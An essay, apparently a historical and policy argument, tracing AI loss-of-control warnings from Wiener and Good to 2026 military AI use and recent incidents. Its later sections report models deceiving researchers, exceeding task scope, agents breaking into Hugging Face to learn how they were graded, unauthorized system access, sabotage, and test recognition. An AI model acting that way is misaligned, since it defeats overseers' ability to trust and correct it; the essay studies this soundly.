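In 1949 The New York Times asked Wiener for an essay on the machine age, then rejected it. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he retold old stories about wishes that go wrong. He predicted that machines would do what people ask of them, not "what we ought to ask them to do".

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener discussed a French friar's idea of a machine for governing states. He thought such a machine was far too crude to take power by itself, and that the real danger was a group of people using it to control everybody else. But he also warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make decisions people could accept. In 1952 he still described the danger of machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", in a paper that Samuel (1981) discusses in *The Future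 of Automatic Machinery*.

By the end of the decade Wiener was more worried, and his main example was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program changes the weights between games, choosing ones that would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture adapted for *Science*, Wiener (1960) concluded that such machines had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

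He argued that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only years after it has finished its task, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. He didn't claim that machines were smarter than people, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who can't stand up because his muscles, though sound, send no information about his position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could stop the machinery at any moment, but he might still go bankrupt because he learned about the huge stock of unsold bottles six months too late.

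Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure the goal they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire". This is an early statement of the problem that safety researchers now call misalignment. It doesn't cover a machine that resists shutdown, although Wiener came close to that idea when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but he thought nobody could be completely both.

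Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train on would probably wipe out humanity. RAND's strategists relied on games for the same reason. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while the country was destroyed. In this example, the danger from the people in command is hard to separate from the danger of losing control, because generals choose the game and the machine finds a way to win it that they never intended.

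### Samuel's answer

Arthur Samuel was well placed to reply because he had written a checkers program that learned and that beat him. In Science in September 1960, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that barring a malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints these passages.

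Samuel was right that his program had no will. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it. Wiener's argument depends only on what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can approve of a goal and be appalled by a step the machine derives from it. "Put in" is also ambiguous. Samuel's instructions produced the program's final weights, so in one sense he had put them in, but he didn't know beforehand what they would be.

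Samuel had a better argument, which Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for Fortune. Samuel thought that people need a deeper understanding than the intelligence they want to simulate in order to teach it to a machine, so their ability to control machines will grow along with the machines. He still expected programs that rewrote their own rules, and even programs that told one machine how to design a more powerful one. He allowed one exception, an artificial brain complex enough to act independently, but guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

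Neural networks have undermined this argument. Engineers got them to recognize faces and translate languages without knowing how to write down a method for either. The networks' abilities grew faster than engineers' understanding, which Samuel thought impossible. In 1981 Samuel called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and said events had shown them to be largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment of the previous twenty years' computers, but few of those computers learned anything, and people could stop most of them in time.

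Other critics in the Fortune article warned about computers without comparing them to genies or slaves. The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought computers were risky because they did not think like people. A human decision-maker has many motives and is supposed to do the right thing even in unforeseen situations, whereas the computers of his day pursued one assigned problem and could deal only with what their programmers had anticipated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in Science, feared that military systems would react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck found these warnings one-sided. He trusted competition to punish any business that handed its judgment to a machine. That may be true of businesses, but it doesn't address the danger from military systems.

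### Simon's forecast and Good's argument

Herbert Simon's 1957 lecture to operations researchers was mainly a forecast, though it is often read as a warning. He said there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the foreseeable future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This revolution, he said, would force man to "consider his role" in a world where machines outstripped his intellectual power and speed. Transcend Media Service's *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), a reprint of an essay by the historian Edward Geist, quotes these lines. Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He still stood by these predictions in 1964, but the chess forecast came true only in the late 1990s.

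The passage is about people losing their place as the most intelligent beings, which was also Turing's point about feeling humbled. It contains nothing about machines pursuing the wrong goals. This is consistent with the General Problem Solver, whose users supplied the goal.

Good went further. In a 1959 lecture at IBM he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. The version that people usually quote is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

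1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

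The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when there was an easier way of making men. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

The fourth step is less certain than Good thought. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on a scale of design ability, and each machine designs a successor that is 50 percent better. The tenth successor scores more than 5,700. But if the improvement halves each time, from 50 percent to 25, then 12.5 and so on, no successor scores above about 238. Good's reasoning shows that improvement can continue, but not how fast the gains shrink.

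Geist thinks the gains from a machine improving itself shrink quickly. He points out that Simon and Newell tried to make the General Problem Solver improve itself, without success. In the 1970s AI researchers concluded that a program's power came from its knowledge and hardly at all from its method of inference, so a machine couldn't become superintelligent by improving that method. But Geist was generalizing from programs whose knowledge people had to enter by hand. A network that learns from examples doesn't need people to enter its knowledge, though it still needs the examples. I. J. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

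Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since the first machine is by definition already far more intelligent than anyone who might want to control it. The proviso is also circular, because people could rely on the machine's answer only if it was already docile. Good didn't explain how to make a machine docile in his monograph, which runs to more than fifty pages and is mostly about meaning, memory and assemblies of nerve cells. He did remark that it was curious how seldom anyone made his point about control outside science fiction. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage in full.

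People who quote Good often leave out the proviso, as the filmmaker James Barrat complains. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," which suggests that Good did not oppose the technology. But Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that in 1998 Good wrote a short biographical note for an award ceremony, though nobody read it out there. In the note, Good said that he had written that sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

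This late version of Good's warning depends on both kinds of danger. The machines can take over because rival states won't stop building them, and historians of the Cold War know a great deal about such rivalries.

### Ten researchers at Lake Como

In 1972 ten researchers in machine intelligence met at Lake Como in Italy, at what historians call the Serbelloni conference, to discuss the social implications of their work. The participants included John McCarthy, who had organized the Dartmouth workshop, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, finds their approaches varied and contradictory. The researchers raised ethical questions and predicted risks from machine intelligence, but they put off acting on those risks to an uncertain future.

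At least some of the risks were of the kind that historians write about. Michie's son Jonathan described the meeting in a 2026 letter to the Guardian, and a summary of the letter on the news site AInauten mentions his father's concern about widespread social coercion driven by automation. This evidence is thin because it comes from a summary of one letter, which a relative wrote more than fifty years after the meeting.

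The delay had some justification. The most impressive programs of 1972 moved imaginary blocks around, and it is hard to design safeguards for a machine when nobody knows how it will work. But the researchers could hardly have expected their field to fade away. Michie said in lectures that November, which he turned into *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), that the subject was evidently "here to stay". People who plan to act only once machines are more capable need to decide in advance how capable, because otherwise they will always have a reason to wait longer.

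### What the historians do with the warnings

Only a search of the full texts could show whether *The Closed World*, *Machine Dreams*, *The Cybernetic Brain* and Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* quote Wiener's article, Samuel's reply or Good's paper. Without that search, it isn't fair to say that these books leave the warnings out. The historians' essays and interviews, and reviews and excerpts of their books, are better evidence of what each historian was trying to explain.

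Edwards explains the fear that machines will escape control as a symptom of its time, at least when it appears in films like *The Terminator*. But Wiener had argued for the same fear in a leading scientific journal in 1960, while the Air Force was still installing SAGE. Edwards could have used that argument, since Wiener's example was a military machine trained on a simulation that its owners mistook for war. An account that considers only fiction about computers taking over makes the fear look less reasoned than it was.

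Galison studies where Wiener's ideas came from. He takes the Manichean devil, the opponent who bluffs, from Wiener's own writing and uses it to describe sciences built around a calculating human enemy. Wiener's fear that the machine itself might follow a policy nobody wanted came later than the events Galison set out to explain. Mirowski also chose a subject, why economists describe people as computers, that doesn't require him to discuss whether computers will obey.

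Pickering's case is harder. He recommends Ashby's way of living with machines that surprise their makers, and Wiener's point about speed is a direct objection to it, since people can adjust to a surprise only if they have time. Pickering can leave Wiener's article out of his history, but he needs to answer it to defend his recommendation. Kline writes about the rise and decline of cybernetics in America, including Wiener's public reputation, so the quarrel with Samuel belongs in his book more naturally than in any of the others, and leaving it out would be a real flaw.

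Powell's article shows that historians in this tradition can make such warnings their subject. It appeared in the "biometric state" section of the 2023 journal issue on the "Management Age". *An introduction to the history of AI* says that entanglements among states, companies and universities shaped the early researchers' concerns. That may well be true, but this explanation of their worries doesn't address whether they were right.

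The same introduction helps explain why historians seldom ask. According to it, the first sociologists and anthropologists to study AI insisted that knowledge is social and embodied, and requires capacities that computers "would always lack". If they were right, no machine could ever be capable enough to escape human control, and the warnings would be interesting only for what they reveal about the people who gave them. Scholars who accept this premise choose their subject partly on the basis of a forecast about machines that historical methods can't test.

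## Where does the historians' account fit the AI of 2026?

The historians also make claims about power, which current events can support or contradict. The books on the Cold War repeatedly make four such claims: AI serves people in command, its military value is overstated, rivalry between states drives its development and is used to excuse its risks, and a human formally in charge may have little real control. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best test of these claims so far, because the US military had never before used AI so heavily to choose targets.

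### Maven

The Maven Smart System is targeting software that the company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to a 2017 project that searched drone footage for militants' hideouts. It now works roughly as follows:

1. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield.
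2. It lists possible targets of a given kind, such as missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. For a chosen target, it suggests which unit should strike, from what direction and with what weapons.
4. An officer makes the selection by clicking on a screen.
5. After the strike, it goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

In February 2024, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, first said publicly that Maven had helped find the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. After 38 days, US forces had struck more than 13,000, by the White House's count.

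The claim that AI serves command holds here. The officers who ran Igloo White would have recognized much of this, apart from the ranking and the language model.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026) has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

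Their first explanation was that people were to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that the compound was probably on a target list compiled over decades. Analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images, and an internet search could have turned up the school. But the Los Angeles Times later found that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected.

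In July, CNN's sources added that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about badly outdated intelligence. The commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the warnings were part of the platform officers used to develop targets.

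Bloomberg's account in October gave the software a larger role. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, adds that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

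These accounts mostly fit together. An old record described the school as a military facility, the software put that record on a list of recommendations, and nobody checked it properly. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission's conclusion about the point of impact is compatible with the other explanations, because a crew can hit the building it aims at while believing it is a naval base.

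The real dispute is about how much the software contributed.

| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the United States hit the school? | Its own preliminary inquiry found that it did, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility |
| Did military records mislabel the site? | Reports agree, but they rely on unnamed officials |
| Did commanders bypass warnings? | Three sources told CNN so, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would settle it |
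| Did Maven recommend the site? | Bloomberg's sources say yes; in March officials thought new technology an unlikely cause |
| What did Claude do? | Disputed. The Decoder credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as summarizing documents |
| Would officers have chosen the site without Maven? | Unknown |

The New York Times (2026) takes a middle position, writing that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, and that a human made the final decision. Amnesty International USA, which reports his remarks, accused him of shifting the blame. Even if his answer is honest, it is a problem because it means the maker of a model can't say what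 the model did in a war.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true in the narrow sense that the program worked as designed. By November the company was promoting its concern for civilian protection (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026).

### Who was in control

People approved the strike, and nobody claims that Maven launched the missiles by itself. The historians' question is how much those people could really decide. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks they could decide very little. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

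A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take much longer, because many reviewers can work at once and they normally check targets in the day or two before a strike. If each target needs an hour of one person's attention, 42 people working 12-hour shifts could check all 1,000 in two days. A military that can afford the missiles can afford 42 reviewers, or several times as many. The pace meant that careful review needed more people, but commanders still decided how many to assign and how long to give them.

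If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders had plenty of control and used it to go faster. The officers who received a long list and a deadline presumably had much less. So the claim that the human is powerless is true of only some people in the chain, and it could become an excuse for the commanders who set the pace.

Minab also complicates the case for using less AI in war. Software that compares old and new satellite images might well have detected the wall and the entrance. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Edwards might call this one more patch on a leaky container, but computers are good at catching changes between photographs that people miss. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed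 290 people.

Outsiders can't judge whether the new checks work. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. By early July the Pentagon hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

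### Language models in a nuclear crisis

According to people Albergotti interviewed, Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning in future, and perhaps to suggest strategies. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how such models act in a simulated nuclear crisis. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower, six times against each rival and once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

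In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a 30-step version of Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The steps were described to the models in words, without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

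Payne's percentages work out to these records, leaving out the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | No deadline (won–lost) | With a deadline (won–lost) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 33% |

The models bluffed unprompted. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and no model ever made concessions or withdrew, even when losing.

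These are small numbers, and no people played the same scenarios for comparison. Every game also ended with a winner, but winning is an odd measure of success in a nuclear crisis and is close to the "nominal victory on points" that Wiener feared. A historian could add that Payne built Cold War strategy into the test by giving the players Kahn's ladder. But the ladder also had steps leading down, and the models never went all the way to conceding. The effect of deadlines matters most for a system like Maven. Staff who had asked GPT-5.2 for advice only without a time limit might have wrongly expected it to be as cautious under one.

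### Real strikes, doubtful victory

Igloo White's officials counted destroyed trucks that nobody could find. In Iran the destruction was real, and the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among those killed on the first day. The machines can also do more than sort reports, as models showed when they broke into AISI's simulated network. So if the historians are claiming that such tools don't work, their claim is out of date.

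The claim holds up much better when applied to what the tools achieve. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran, now under Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This resembles Edwards's account of Vietnam. One war can't show that AI never brings victory, and Iran might have held out just as long against slower bombing.

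### Rivalry as a motive and an excuse

The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a strategic asset. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese labs had been using such centers abroad to get around the ban on importing the chips. One of them, Moonshot, reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

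A month earlier, on 16 October, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

These controls show that rivalry shapes policy, but they don't simply speed AI up. The American rule, for example, may slow Moonshot down considerably. To show that people use rivalry to excuse risk, a critic needs cases in which they accept a danger because a rival might get ahead.

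Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening to risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. He proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose people to more risk than they accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for far less. He thought technical experts should measure the risks and let democratic institutions decide which were acceptable.

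No such institution has set a threshold for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and safety organizations have set their own instead, and they justify weaker standards by pointing to a race with China and to speculative risks of extinction. They also use established engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", loosely, so a system can sound as if it had passed tests it never took. The Cold War comparison is effective because Starr set his limits during a real arms race.

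But Starr's limits were for power stations. Nobody held a comparable public debate about the risk of keeping bombers ready for war, and the strategists whom Edwards and Wilson describe were a small circle who mostly talked to each other. Khlaaf and Myers West also put people with opposite aims in one group. Some of those who warn of extinction want to halt the technology, not speed up its military use. Minab supports their general point about haste, since commanders reportedly ignored a safeguard to save time. But they were in a hurry to bomb Iran, and there are no reports that they were thinking about China.

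### Companies that can say no

Edwards's history begins at a time when the government spent several times as much as industry on computer research. Private companies now lead AI research, and more than a billion people use AI, mostly for non-military purposes. The claim that "AI serves command" is therefore false of AI in general, unless "command" also includes every employer and advertiser, a definition so broad that the claim would apply to almost any technology.

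A company with other customers can also refuse the military. Anthropic declined to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon barred it from military work and labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026), a federal judge ruled the label illegal in August and permanently blocked it. None of the Cold War laboratories in these histories had a comparable dispute with its funder.

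Anthropic's refusal was narrower than it sounds, because Claude had been part of Maven for more than a year when the war began. The refusal also did little to limit what the military could do. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited other AI companies, including OpenAI, to replace Anthropic.

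## What does the historians' account miss about loss of control?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the military could use Claude for, and both took for granted that Claude would do what its users told it to. The historians' questions suit that kind of dispute well but help much less when a machine does something nobody ordered. Some scholars have dealt with that possibility by explaining where the fear of it came from, and others by assuming that no machine would ever be capable enough to act that way.

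### Arguments from origins

The argument from origins is that nobody needs to take the fear of machines escaping control seriously, because it comes from a disreputable source, such as Cold War paranoia or the transhumanist wish to replace humanity. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* advises readers who hear about existential risk from AI to "look under the hood", in a series that connects such ideas with eugenics. Morozov's essay in Boston Review describes scholars and activists he calls "refuseniks", who on similar grounds reject AI itself as "irreparably tainted at its core".

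The CIA's fear of Soviet cybernetics shows why tracing a fear to its origins isn't enough to refute it. The CIA's fear did grow out of Cold War habits of mind, and an official who knew this had good reason to be suspicious of it. But it was refuted by looking at the Soviet computer centers, none of which belonged to a network.

Origins do affect how much weight to give somebody's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then an expert warns of it. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by

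P(expert warns, if the danger is real) ÷ P(expert warns, if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and that an expert would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25 percent. If a historian then shows that the expert's funding or politics would have led him to warn 90 percent of the time either way, the estimate should return to 10 percent. Lowering it further would require evidence about the machines. This correction applies only to testimony, whereas Wiener and Good gave arguments whose steps anyone can check without trusting them.

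### The assumption that AI would fail

Morozov also mentions "AI futilitarians", who enjoyed explaining why AI would never succeed. He wrote in 2024 that their position seemed to be "in crisis". The first sociologists to study AI made a similar assumption, and that assumption gave scholars a reason to dismiss warnings about machines.

Those warnings could still be wrong even though the assumption has failed, because people might be able to fully control a very capable machine. But someone would have to show that they can, and a history of who funded the machine isn't enough to show it.

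### Geist's case against superintelligence

Edward Geist, a historian of the Cold War, argued for his view of machines instead of assuming it. His essay appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2015, and Transcend Media Service reprinted it. He was reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015) called a "must-read". Geist saw no barrier to AI as capable as a person, but thought the history of AI made superintelligence "a practical impossibility". He reasoned as follows:

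1. The General Problem Solver could solve any puzzle that its users fully specified. Most real problems are hard because nobody has fully specified them.
2. A program's power comes from its knowledge, and "almost any inference method will do".
3. It can't get the knowledge just by thinking, either. New technology takes experiments and countless failures, however clever the inventor.
4. Adding knowledge has limits too. By the end of the 1980s, mathematical analyses had shown that even simple systems for representing knowledge could, in the worst case, take exponentially long to answer a question.
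5. A machine clever enough to invent its own concepts would keep changing what its goals mean, so nobody could keep it friendly by giving it good goals at the start.

His best example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own concepts, including its rules for finding new rules. In 1981 Lenat used it to enter a national wargame tournament in which each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. Experienced players laughed at its strange fleet and lost to it. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 the program won again with a completely different strategy. But most of its original ideas were stupid. Lenat had to weed them out, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit. He also had to watch for harmful changes that EURISKO made to its own control structure, and in the end he limited its ability to modify itself.

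Geist was right about the importance of knowledge, but some systems now produce their own. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human ability is not a ceiling for AI, and they cite AlphaGo Zero as an example. In 2017 this program started with only the rules of the board game Go and played nearly five million games against itself. Within three days it could beat the program that had defeated one of the world's best players. It went through many failures, as Geist would expect, but far faster than any person could. He was wrong that the method of inference hardly matters, since language models do much better at mathematics and programming when developers train them to reason at length before answering.

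Go is as closed a world as SHRDLU's table of blocks, so evidence from Go doesn't address Geist's point about problems that nobody has specified, which still has some support. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

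But the range of loosely specified work that machines can do is growing quickly. In a progress report the same month, METR wrote that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take people weeks. OpenAI's models later worked out for themselves how to get into AISI's simulated network.

Machines now also take part in designing their successors, which the General Problem Solver never did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints a list of complaints in which a critic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The company's chief executive answered that this was ordinary business. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already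 crossed an early warning threshold. This is some way from an intelligence explosion. The gains may still shrink as Geist expected, and experiments in a laboratory or a factory will stay slower than those on a computer.

Geist needs a limit that lets machines reach the human level but stops them soon afterwards, and his point about exponential time doesn't establish one. If each new fact doubled the time a machine needed to answer, ten more facts would make it take 1,024 times as long. But the analyses he cites concern the worst case, and brains face hard problems too. Geist himself says that people get by on fallible rules of thumb, which machines can also use.

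Geist's claim about changing goals works against his own conclusion. He meant it as an objection to Bostrom's plan for keeping a superintelligence friendly, but he thought it also applied to machines no cleverer than people, and he expected their goals to drift towards some equivalent of survival and reproduction. If he is right, nobody can rely on a capable machine to keep the goals its makers gave it, and the only reassurance left is his forecast that machines won't become much more capable than people. That forecast is now the weakest part of the essay, although his mechanism may not be the one that matters, since today's models don't rewrite their own concepts the way EURISKO did.

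His practical advice has held up better. He wanted policymakers to worry about uses of AI that make existing weapons faster and deadlier, such as submarine-hunting drones that could upset nuclear deterrence. Readers can accept that advice without sharing his view of superintelligence.

### Machines that don't do as they are told

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

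A historian could easily find out who paid for this model and who stood to profit from it, but the answers would all suggest that OpenAI should have released it. To explain why it didn't, the historian would have to describe what the model did. Still, those details come from a newspaper's account of private tests. The case is evidence of misalignment, but nobody lost control of the model, since OpenAI stopped it by not releasing it.

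In a more extreme case that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the security practitioners' view and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They point out that such agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

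A historian of institutions could write about OpenAI's negligence using existing methods. But negligence explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked another company when nobody had asked them to.

Other evidence from 2026 is weaker. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems, but the models had been told they were in a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Case studies can show that such behavior happens, but not how often.

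In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They also questioned the report's methodology, according to Mowshowitz.

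METR's reviewers called their review relatively lightweight, and they relied on Anthropic's account of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. Like the futilitarians, the reviewers thought people were safe because machines couldn't do enough. But METR was judging particular models at a particular time, and its reassurance will stop applying as models improve.

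### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training language models on human feedback, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nothing slows progress.

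If a takeover requires such a system, Christiano's two one-year figures imply a roughly 30 percent chance of a takeover once the system exists (0.10 ÷ 0.33). This is only a rough reading, since he may have made different assumptions for each figure. The calculation does separate how capable machines will be from whether people can control them, and a skeptic might dispute either number.

Christiano's estimate is one expert's judgment, and no long record of similar cases supports his numbers. Other experts give much lower ones. But financial interest doesn't explain his warning well. He wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately, and OpenAI would lose a great deal if it took his advice. By the rule for weighing testimony, his warning therefore counts for more than the same warning from someone with a product to sell.

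### What the historians can answer

Historians can fairly reply that they explain power and don't make forecasts. Mirowski's history of economics is no worse for failing to predict what a language model will do. But a scholar who calls loss of control a distraction is making a forecast. Milton Mueller, who has studied information policy for four decades, argues that doomsday scenarios misunderstand how societies shape technology, according to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*. Societies have usually shaped technologies by noticing harm and correcting it. They could do the same with AI if the harm comes slowly enough and the machines don't prevent the correction.

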